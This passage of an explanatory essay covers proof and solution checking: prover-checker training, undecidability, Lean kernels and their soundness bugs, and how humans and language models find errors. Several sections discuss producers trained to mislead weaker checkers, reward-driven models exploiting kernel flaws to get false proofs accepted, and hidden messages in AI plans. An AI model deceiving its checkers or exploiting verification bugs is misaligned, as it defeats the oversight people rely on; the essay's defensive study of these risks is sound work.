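In the first experiment, the task was to decide whether two graphs with about ten points each were the same up to relabelling. The researchers made the checker too weak to answer reliably alone. With nip, it learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly, but the other protocols did not improve its performance. Hammond and Adam-Day think this is mostly because the task suits nip, since the checker can pick a point in one graph and request a matching point in the other from the producer. In adp the checker cannot send queries,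 and with two producers the method is harder to learn. Queries helped most when the checker could not solve the task without them.

The second experiment used Python programming problems. For each problem, the researchers took two human solutions and had the language model GPT-4o-mini put a subtle bug into one, usually by changing only a few characters. GPT-4o was the producer and GPT-4o-mini the checker, and both trained for eight rounds on their own successful exchanges. All protocols were somewhat more accurate than a checker trained alone, and nip and mnip did best, with a gain of about 11%. The researchers also ran each test case ten times and counted those that the checker got wrong every time. Most protocols had considerably fewer of these than the lone checker, and mnip had the fewest.

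Part of that advantage may come from the lone checker's handicap in training. It accepted too few programs at the start, and training on its own correct verdicts made this worse. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the right answers during training, its accuracy rose much more than the protocols' average accuracy, which hardly changed. The correction did reduce the number of cases that each protocol always got wrong.

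The evidence comes from only two tasks and two models, both now old. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their method should not be taken as a guarantee of safety, and that it trains a powerful model partly to mislead a weaker one. Their checker can also make mistakes, so no bound like the 1 in 1,024 one applies to it.

### Programs that no checker can judge

For some questions, no amount of computing power is enough. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program, whether it ever stops. Suppose a program H could do this. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of H's answer. If the answer is that D stops, D runs for ever, and if the answer is that D runs for ever, D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

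Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none have. For example, no checker can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly. Given any program P, one can write a second program that runs P and then sorts its own input. The second program sorts correctly if P stops and returns nothing if P runs forever, so a checker that could decide whether any given program sorts correctly would solve the halting problem.

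If a program stops, the record of its run proves that it does, however long that record is. But no system of certificates can cover every program that runs for ever. If one did, a computer could determine whether any given program stops by running it while trying every possible certificate, and no procedure can do that for all programs.

A sound checker is still possible if it may leave some programs undecided. For example, it could accept only programs without loops or recursion, which always stop. Fortnow points out in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that people generally understood how a well-designed program was supposed to work, even though Rice's theorem limits what can be decided about programs in general. With neural networks, he writes, we can mostly only observe which outputs follow from which inputs.

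### Is checking easier than producing?

Checking a solution can be harder than producing one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates this with the halting problem. Writing a program that stops is trivial, but no general procedure can check whether any given program stops. He argues that people who have thought a lot about NP often conclude that checking is easier because they are drawing on a biased sample, since NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

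One reply to the post is that producing a program and checking one are different tasks, because the producer can choose which program to write, while the checker must handle any program it is given. For a fixed yes-or-no question, checking can never be harder than answering, since the checker could ignore any certificate and work out the answer itself. Similarly, recognising a large number as the product of two primes is hard only if the producer who multiplied them keeps them secret.

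Several replies therefore suggest that users should accept only outputs they can check. If a user asks for a program that stops and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, the user can ask for another. More generally, the user can require a proof with every output and reject any output whose proof is missing or too hard to check. Similarly, many websites don't let visitors enter raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in, because it is hard to tell whether a piece of it is harmless. They accept a simpler format in which harmful code is much easier to exclude.

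Wentworth answers that such examples leave out the difficulty an opponent adds. A producer trying to deceive will look for outputs that fool both the checker and the user, so rejecting the doubtful ones may not be enough. This objection is strong if the user judges outputs by whether they look right, but much weaker if a sound checker demands a proof, because no strategy gets a wrong output past it. The user does lose every right output whose producer cannot find a proof that the checker can handle.

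One commenter then turned to software security, arguing that security holes are hard to find but usually easy to confirm once somebody points them out, so AI systems could help people oversee other AI systems. Another objected that people could keep fixing holes this way and still have no reason to believe that none were left. The two were partly discussing different claims. One example is enough to prove that a program has a hole or that a formula has a solution, but no single example can prove that there are none. A third commenter similarly argued that reading an AI's plan does not make it easy to verify that the plan contains no hidden message.

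### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The belief that solutions are much harder to find than to check rests partly on conjectures. The best known is that P ≠ NP, where *P* is the class of questions that a program can answer quickly without a certificate. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether a formula has a solution when each condition mentions at most three variables. They conjectured that for some constant *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest formulas with *n* variables. Checking a solution takes only about as long as reading the formula.

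In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a method that takes fewer steps. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found its core method without human input. Both companies supplied Lean proofs. Ignoring constant factors, the exponent is now *n* times log log *n*/√(log *n*). This fraction shrinks towards zero very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is still about 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰.

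The refutation changes nothing for any formula that a computer could store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. Szeider also checked the statement that Lean had verified and found it correct, though its bound is slightly weaker than the paper's. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no method in a related family can beat the older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

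The theoretical loss is also smaller than it first appeared. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments no longer work as they stand. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them still hold in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1990. This conjecture implies, for example, that no method solves 3-SAT in about 2 to the power *n*⁰·⁹⁹ steps, and the new methods are consistent with it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the new methods don't speed up problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating those problems into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

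The refutation improves interactive proofs slightly. Goenka and Jhanwar use the new counting methods to reduce the producer's work in the sum-check protocol for formulas whose number of conditions grows no faster than the number of variables. The checker's work and the chance of accepting a false claim stay the same.

P versus NP remains open. Proving that P = NP would require a method for 3-SAT that takes at most a fixed power of *n* steps, which is far faster than the new methods. One way to prove that P ≠ NP is to show that some problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than every fixed power of the input's length. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that nobody has even proved that any problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than in direct proportion to the input's length. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect a person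 or a machine to prove it in his lifetime. A reader of his blog replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. Fortnow gives that reply some support in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), where he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI models finding proofs themselves within five years.

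## Having a machine check a proof line by line

Human proofs leave out most of their steps. People, language models or the proof assistant's own automation have to fill in the missing steps before the assistant's kernel can check the proof.

### From a line of text to the kernel

In the talk *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant, gives a definition and a one-line proof that 3 is odd:

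```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines *n* as odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some natural number *k*. The second line states that 3 is odd and gives a proof in two parts. The first part gives 1 as the value of *k*. The second part, `by decide`, has Lean prove the remaining claim, that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.

`decide` is a *tactic*, a program that builds part of a proof. Lean already has a procedure for deciding whether two natural numbers are equal. The tactic writes a short expression, a *proof term*, which amounts to "this procedure returns true for 3 and 2 × 1 + 1, so they are equal". Naskrecki shows in *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* that the proof term for 2 + 2 = 4 has two main pieces. One is a general theorem that a statement holds if its decision procedure returns "true", and the other is a proof that true equals true.

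The kernel receives the statement and the proof term. Every expression in Lean has a *type*. The type of 1 is "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. The kernel works out the term's type by fixed rules and compares that type with the statement. In this example, it confirms that 1 is a natural number, and it runs the decision procedure itself and gets "true". A very short term can therefore require a long calculation.

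If the author had written 2 instead of 1, the remaining statement would be 3 = 5, and the tactic would normally report that it had failed. If a bug made it produce a term anyway, the kernel would run the procedure, get "false" and reject the term. The same applies to every tactic, which is why the Lean Language Reference states that bugs in tactics do not threaten Lean's soundness. They can only prevent a user from proving something true. The release notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describe a bug in a tactic called `grind`, which could treat two ways of writing the same binary number as different numbers. In one case `grind` built a proof on this mistake, and the kernel rejected it. The kernel also checks Lean proofs written by a language model, so the model's mistakes do not threaten soundness either.

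Even a kernel with no bugs can accept a false statement if the rules it applies are flawed. Logicians already knew that Lean's rules are free of contradiction exactly if standard set theory remains so when one adds infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sizes. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove the stronger result that exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers are provable in both systems. Trusting Lean's rules therefore means trusting somewhat more than standard set theory.

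### What a recipient should run

How much checking a Lean file needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit a bug. For honest work, the blue double check marks that the editor shows beside a proved theorem are enough. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. Training a model to get proofs accepted rewards it for exploiting any flaw that gets them accepted. De Moura's talk quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that this kind of training is very good at finding backdoors.

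Buzzard asks four questions about Lean code. Only the first, whether the formal statement matches the claim, needs a human reader. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes the other three: whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Software can do most of the checking for these three.

The first step is to compile the proof. Code can run while Lean compiles a file, so Buzzard compiles AI-generated projects in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where they cannot delete other files. A file that compiles under one version of Lean may not compile under another, so a producer should say which version to use. Artificial Wasteland, a site that a language model writes, tested the 26 Lean files behind its pages and found that two no longer compiled under the newest release. The site repaired both without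 changing any theorem.

Next, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, however indirectly. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses up to three:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that is not empty.
- `Quot.sound` lets related objects count as equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 do when they stand for the same fraction.

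The list also reveals any use of `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, because `sorry` uses a special axiom called `sorryAx`. This axiom appears in the list even if the gap is in a minor lemma far away in the code. In *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem*, Chow, Liao and Qin (2026) rely on this in a project of 1.9 million lines. They count a theorem as finished only if it compiles and its axiom list contains neither `sorryAx` nor any axiom that the project added. They don't promise that unrelated parts of the code meet this standard.

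A producer may add an axiom honestly, to assume an earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but someone then has to check that result in another way. In an online discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) estimated that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". A change in which of Lean's three standard axioms a proof uses matters much less. Artificial Wasteland found a one-line theorem about even numbers that uses two of them in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in 4.36.0, because the newer version uses a different proof of a library fact.

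### Comparator

A file from an untrusted producer can also interfere with how Lean interprets or displays a theorem, so the statement on the screen may not be the one the kernel checked. Lean's *Comparator* is a tool that deals with this by having the recipient supply the statement. It works as follows:

1. The recipient writes the theorem in a separate file, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The producer supplies a file with the same theorem and a full proof.
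2. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox and exports the result.
3. It confirms that the two statements match, along with every definition they depend on.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms on the recipient's list.
5. It runs the exported proof through the kernel.

If every step succeeds, the producer has proved the recipient's statement. This assumes that the sandbox and the kernel work and that the recipient's file imports only trustworthy code. It also assumes that the recipient did not compile the producer's file beforehand, because doing so could have let that file alter the recipient's file.

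Comparator's check is less conclusive if the recipient leaves part of the statement open. Suppose a recipient wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and asks for a statement *S* and a proof that the hypothesis holds if and only if *S* does. The recipient expects *S* to be "true" or "false", but a producer could choose the Riemann hypothesis itself as *S*, which would make the proof trivial. Comparator would accept it, so according to its documentation, any such answer needs an additional check, possibly by a person.

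The last check uses other kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others, including nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in the programming language Rust.

### A day of checks on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that is closely tied to the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 an AI-written Lean proof of it appeared. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Claude Code to run the checks the same day and posted the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). By that evening they stood as follows:

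| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | no errors |
| List the axioms of the five main theorems | only the three standard ones |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | accepted |
| nanoda on the full exported proof | accepted in 28 minutes |
| Current version of con-leche, another kernel | accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean, a third alternative kernel | accepted, with a higher step limit for five files |
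| Versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean | declined |
| Full Comparator run | still in progress |

The two kernels that declined the proof were older versions that could not handle one of its definitions, and they did not find a mistake in it. Similarly, lean4lean at first ran out of steps on five files but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes, but the statement it proves is short and uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. A mathematician can therefore check in a few minutes what the machines proved.

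### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. The proof has 13 million lines, about five times as many as Mathlib.

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. As he recounts on Xena, his computer quickly ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there. In principle anyone can repeat such a check, but few people own a machine that can run it.

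Finite groups describe symmetry, and all of them are built from simple groups. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, known as the sporadic groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages across many publications. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, formalised the proof in 24 days. The agents also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

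The kernel exposes errors like these because it rejects a step if one of its conditions is missing, even when an expert would overlook the gap. De Moura's talk has a small example from one of Tao's papers. A step needed *n* − 3 to be greater than zero, but Tao had assumed only that *n* was greater than 2, which allows *n* = 3. Lean could not complete the step, and Tao added a footnote to the published paper. Such an error rarely invalidates a theorem, since the author can often treat the missing case separately or add a condition that was true all along.

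The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check than that of Fermat's theorem, because it depends on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. This argument is weaker against a definition that is too broad, because every finite simple group would still be on the list if the list included an extra group.

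### DeepMind's 28,000 papers

In December 2026 Google DeepMind released formal versions of almost 28,000 papers in mathematics and computer science (Fraga, 2026, *DeepMind usa IA para transformar 28 mil artigos científicos em provas matemáticas*). Its Gemini 4 model translated the papers, about 5,500 of which date from 2026, into nearly 240,000 Lean files. According to the project's website, Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, Lean's kernel has checked the files and they contain no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, but people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the papers.

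The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), reports that 1,109 of the records carry a label meaning Lean refuted a key claim. It also reports the project's warning that a mismatch does not mean the paper is wrong. AI agents reviewed the records, and nobody had yet contacted the papers' authors.

A refutation in Lean proves that the formal statement is false, but the formal statement may differ from the paper's claim. Suppose a paper on graphs says in its introduction that all its graphs are connected, meaning that one can get from any point to any other along the lines. Later it states that a graph with *n* points has at least *n* − 1 lines, which is correct for connected graphs. If the model translates the later sentence alone, the formal statement covers all graphs, and two points with no line between them refute it. Lean's conventions can have the same effect.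 A paper may state that *x*/*x* = 1 with the unstated assumption that *x* is not zero, but in Lean 0/0 is 0, so the statement is false without that assumption.

Some of the 1,109 records may well point to real errors, but the total alone is very weak evidence of how many papers are wrong. The records make up only about 4% of the papers, and a model that mistranslated one key claim in 25 in this way would produce about as many even if every paper were right.

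A reader can often tell whether the paper or the translation is wrong by checking the counterexample against the paper. In the graph example, the two separate points break the rule in the introduction, so the error is in the translation. If a counterexample meets every condition in the paper and the claim fails, the claim is wrong as written, though the cause may be a misprint. This check doesn't depend on Lean or on the translation. Papers without the label may also contain errors, because a model can mistranslate a false claim into a true one and then prove it.

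### A false proof that Lean accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure, starting from any positive whole number, always leads to 1. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and Kumar's copy of nanoda, which was about a week old, accepted it. But the proof was invalid because it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July and reported the bug. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts one can be used to prove anything.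 The developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report and released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

The rules of Lean's logic were sound, but the kernel left out a check they required on one rare kind of definition. Only code that passed a definition directly to the kernel could trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of the software would have caught the problem in ordinary Lean code. Comparator gave no protection, since it uses the same kernel.

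This was one of several such bugs that summer. According to the notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), Lean's developers had fixed another bug six days before the Collatz one. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not affect people who used Comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, which found further mistakes. In September, *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) fixed three more soundness problems found through AI testing. Other proof assistants had similar problems, and a language model helped to find seven bugs in Rocq.

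None of this suggests that many existing Lean theorems are false. People found these bugs by looking for them, and a mathematician writing an ordinary proof would be very unlikely to hit one by accident. The bugs are a concern when the person or model writing a proof would gain from having a false one accepted. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), published on 3 December, that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. He dismisses the apparent cases as publicity stunts.

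### Why several kernels help

De Moura argues for using more kernels, written by different people, to guard against bugs in any one of them. Lean stores each proof as a complete term, so any kernel can check it without running the software that produced it. If two kernels share no code, they are unlikely to share a bug, so a false proof would usually pass both only if each had a separate flaw that let it through.

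The Collatz proof got past both Lean's kernel and nanoda, which had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel never inspected part of the proof, and the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted that part. De Moura takes this as support for independent kernels, since it took two distinct bugs to get a false proof through. The nanoda bug was already known, and Bailey's project had fixed it about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so a recipient with the latest nanoda would have been safe. The website that runs Comparator online now uses nanoda by default, and its maintainers follow nanoda's updates daily.

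But the case also shows that we can't always multiply the kernels' error rates to find how often both would accept a false proof. If each of two kernels wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in a million. That calculation works for accidental errors, but a person or model that knows of a flaw in each kernel can write a single proof that exploits both. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the proof appeared so soon after the nanoda report, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report.

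Having several kernels also helps less if one copies another. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because the affected part closely followed the official code. Lean had three kernels at the time, but in a sense they provided only two independent checks.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which a second checker caught a soundness error that the proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He argues that storing full proofs for rechecking is a burden, and that the second check can fail too. He prefers an older design in which the programming language prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so the proofs don't need to be stored. He acknowledges that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs.

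De Moura's account, published two days after Paulson's post, weakens the objection. OpenAI's system found new mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These results show that nanoda would have stopped most of the known attacks from that summer. But they came from deliberate tests, so they do not show that a second checker has ever kept mathematicians from believing a false theorem.

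### Proving a kernel correct

Another option is to prove that a kernel never accepts a contradiction. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that ordinary testing is not enough because soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur in situations that the developer never considered and so didn't test. A proof has to cover those situations too.

Con-leche, the kernel that checked the Riemann proof in three minutes, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with such a proof. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that if con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, then they all have an interpretation in set theory that makes the theorems true. A contradiction is false under every interpretation, so con-leche can never accept one as long as the set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

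The checking is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in the official kernel could in theory have let a faulty proof through, but only if that proof triggered it. A more practical risk is a bug in the compiler that turns con-leche's code into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The two compilers are unlikely to share a bug, so a recipient who runs both con-leche and con-ron has good protection against compiler errors.

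Project size is now the harder problem. In October 2026 de Moura wrote that the current way of using outside kernels could not handle projects as large as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's theorem. One recent project has more than 50 million lines. The developers are working on smaller export files and on ways to recheck only the parts of a project that have changed.

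## Reading an argument that no machine can check

A proof assistant can check only what someone has written in its language. Few arguments are written this way, even in mathematics, so people and language models check the rest by reading. Researchers can measure how well they do this by giving them texts with known errors and counting how many they report.

### Errors planted in medical papers

The trial in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998) used a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. The researchers put eight weaknesses into it and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent reports commented on an average of two. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no difference to the number they found.

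*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each reviewer was due to receive the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers had training after the first paper, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but the training had only a small effect. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

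These counts may understate what reviewers noticed, because someone who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the others. But this cannot explain why reviewers who did not reject the papers reported fewer errors than those who did. The error that reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. The published averages cover only missed errors, so they do not show how often reviewers objected to something correct.

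### Mathematicians and short proofs

Mathematicians can disagree about whether even a half-page proof is valid. In a 2013 study, Matthew Inglis and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a short calculus argument. The argument found the integral of 1/*x* by taking the formula for other powers of *x* and letting the exponent approach −1. This step exchanges a limit and an integral, which is not always allowed, and the argument did not justify it. About a quarter of the mathematicians called the proof valid, and the rest called it invalid.

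Most of those who accepted the proof still accepted it after seeing the objection. They thought a proof could leave the gap for the reader to fill, so they had not simply overlooked it. Anyone who asks for a proof to be checked should therefore specify how much detail it must contain, just as they would specify the requirements for a program.

Inglis and Lara Alcock also recorded eye movements as people read short proofs. Mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more than undergraduates did, which suggests they were looking for the unstated reason one line followed from another.

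### Structured proofs

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a way of writing proofs that includes those reasons. He had once tried to expand a half-page textbook proof for an introductory class, and had written five pages before noticing that the proof was wrong. In a *structured proof*, every step is a numbered statement, followed by either a list of the facts that justify it or a proof in smaller numbered steps. Readers can check the details of the steps they doubt and skip the details of the others.

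A problem from the 2024 Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, shows the benefit. It asks for which *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The answer is only *n* = 1. Here is a tempting proof that larger values fail: "Suppose *n* is at least 2, and divide out any factor that *a*, *b* and *c* share. The equation forces *b* to be even, then *a*, then *c*, so they still share a factor of 2, which is a contradiction." In structured form, the middle of the proof becomes:

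1. *b* is even, because 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ − 2*a*ⁿ, which is even.
2. *a* is even.
   - 2.1. *b*ⁿ is divisible by 4, by step 1 and *n* ≥ 2.
   - 2.2. So 2*a*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ − 3*b*ⁿ is divisible by 4, and *a* is even.
3. *c* is even.
   - 3.1. 2*a*ⁿ is divisible by 8, by step 2 and *n* ≥ 2.
   - 3.2. 3*b*ⁿ is divisible by 8, by step 1 and *n* ≥ 2.
   - 3.3. So 4*c*ⁿ is divisible by 8, and *c* is even.

Step 3.2 is wrong. If *b* = 2 and *n* = 2, then 3*b*ⁿ is 12, which is not divisible by 8. The step needs *n* ≥ 3, so the case *n* = 2 requires a different argument. The prose version has the same error but doesn't draw attention to the exponent. A structured proof takes longer to write and can still contain false reasons, but each reason is specific enough for a reader to test.

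OpenAI's o3-mini model made this mistake in early 2025. When it graded its own proof in new conversations, it gave full marks all four times. DeepSeek's R1 model found the flaw in two of four attempts.

### Language models as readers

Larger tests measure how often models accept wrong arguments and how often they reject right ones. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains solutions to difficult questions in several fields. Experts confirmed which solutions were correct and identified what was wrong with the others. For the science questions, the experts, mostly people with PhDs, edited wrong solutions so that a non-expert with internet access might believe them, and marked the first wrong step in each. The medical solutions came from an early version of GPT-4, and most of the questions were ones it had answered incorrectly.

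These were the results for o3-mini, one of the two strongest models in the 2025 tests:

| Subject | Flawed solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Flawed solutions in which it named the right error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 4% | 45% | 62% |
| Mathematics | 1% | 23% | 75% |
| Medicine | 22% | 0% | 66% |

The model o3-mini was too strict in science and too lenient in medicine. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference, which determines what a user should do with a verdict. In science, a rejection was weak evidence of an error, because o3-mini also rejected nearly half of the correct solutions. In medicine, it rejected no correct solutions, but there were only 62 of them.

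A clinician who did the same task judged the medical solutions less accurately than the model, accepting 56% of the flawed solutions and rejecting 8% of the correct ones. Haste was probably not the main reason for these errors, since the clinicians who helped build the medical set reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question.

A later version of the study, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), adds newer models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The best model in each subject correctly identified the error in 69% of the flawed solutions in science, 87% in mathematics and 80% in medicine. Today's strongest models are well ahead of these and would probably do better.

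Published papers are a harder test, because they are long and nobody tells the model where to look. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Guijin Son and colleagues collected 83 papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough for a correction or a retraction. The best model, o3, found 21% of the errors. Only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Some of the rest may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, so at most 94% were false alarms.

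Federico Bianchi and colleagues avoided that uncertainty in *To Err Is Human* (2025) by having experts check the mistakes that a model reported. Their system used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in formulas, calculations, figures and tables in published AI papers. The experts confirmed 263 of the 316 reports they examined, so about one in six was a false alarm. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The study couldn't measure how many mistakes the system missed, because nobody has a full list of the errors in those papers.

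### Why the place of an error matters

In the science test, o3-mini rejected 96% of the flawed solutions but identified the right first error in only 62%. In about a third of the cases, it reached the right verdict but gave a different reason from the experts'. Some of those mismatches were not mistakes by o3-mini. Even when it had the correct solution beside the flawed one, its account of the first error matched the experts' in only 74% of cases. Another language model compared its descriptions with the experts' and may have misjudged some of them.

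A right verdict reached for the wrong reason is a poor basis for trust. Recchia and colleagues argue that a reader who reaches one may be relying on a feature that happens to accompany errors, such as an awkward style, and that this may stop working on harder problems. A reader can also easily pass a yes-or-no test by luck. Tossing a coin gives the right answer half the time, while picking a step at random from a ten-step solution finds the first error only one time in ten.

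Knowing where an error is also makes it easier to confirm and repair. If a reader points to step 3.2 and says that it fails for *b* = 2 and *n* = 2, anyone can confirm the error in a few seconds without trusting the reader, and the author can see what to repair. If the reader says only that the proof is wrong, the author has to search all of it and may not find the error.

In the hardest task in *FindTheFlaws*, models read an explanation with a correct conclusion about whether a program was right but a mistake in its reasoning. The best model identified the mistake in 40% of cases. Human programmers agreed with each other on what the mistake was in only 26%, so the task is hard partly because people disagree about what is wrong with such an explanation.

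### What a trained checker can guarantee

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies how many examples a program needs to learn to check reasoning in ordinary language. The checker reads a problem and the steps so far, then accepts or rejects the latest step. It accepts a solution if it accepts every step.

In the simplest case, the learner receives solutions with the first wrong step marked. It starts with a list of candidate checkers, one of which is assumed to be right, and keeps any candidate that agrees with all the examples. A candidate that errs on more than 1% of solutions has less than a 0.99¹⁸⁵⁰ chance, or about one in 120 million, of agreeing with 1,850 examples. If the list has a million candidates, the chance that any such candidate remains is therefore below 1%.

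This guarantee covers only new solutions of the same kind as the examples. It fails if the producer uses the checker's feedback. A model that learns that its fourth step is wrong will replace that step and try again until a solution passes. Suppose each wrong attempt independently has a 1% chance of passing. After 100 wrong attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 63%. The real risk may be higher, because the revised solutions may be unlike any of the training examples.

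Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal. On most problems, a *trustable* checker must reject every faulty solution, however the producer arrived at it. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees them all, learning such a checker takes no more training problems than the simple goal took examples, because the learner can treat every possible departure from a correct solution as a mistake. However, the checker then rejects any solution outside the given set, even a valid new argument. The method also needs a finite list of possible steps.

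Most problems have many correct solutions, but the learner may see only one for each. If it accepts a solution only when every candidate checker not yet ruled out accepts it, it never accepts a faulty one, because the right checker is among those candidates. But the number of examples it needs may then grow in proportion to the number of candidates rather than to the logarithm of that number.

Balcan and colleagues prove that this drawback is sometimes unavoidable. For example, a problem's possible solutions might fall into a million equal groups, all correct except one, with each candidate checker rejecting a different group. After 250,000 correct examples, at least 750,000 groups remain unseen. A checker that accepts at least half of the correct solutions must accept some from about 250,000 of the unseen groups, so it has about a one in three chance of accepting solutions from the faulty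 one.

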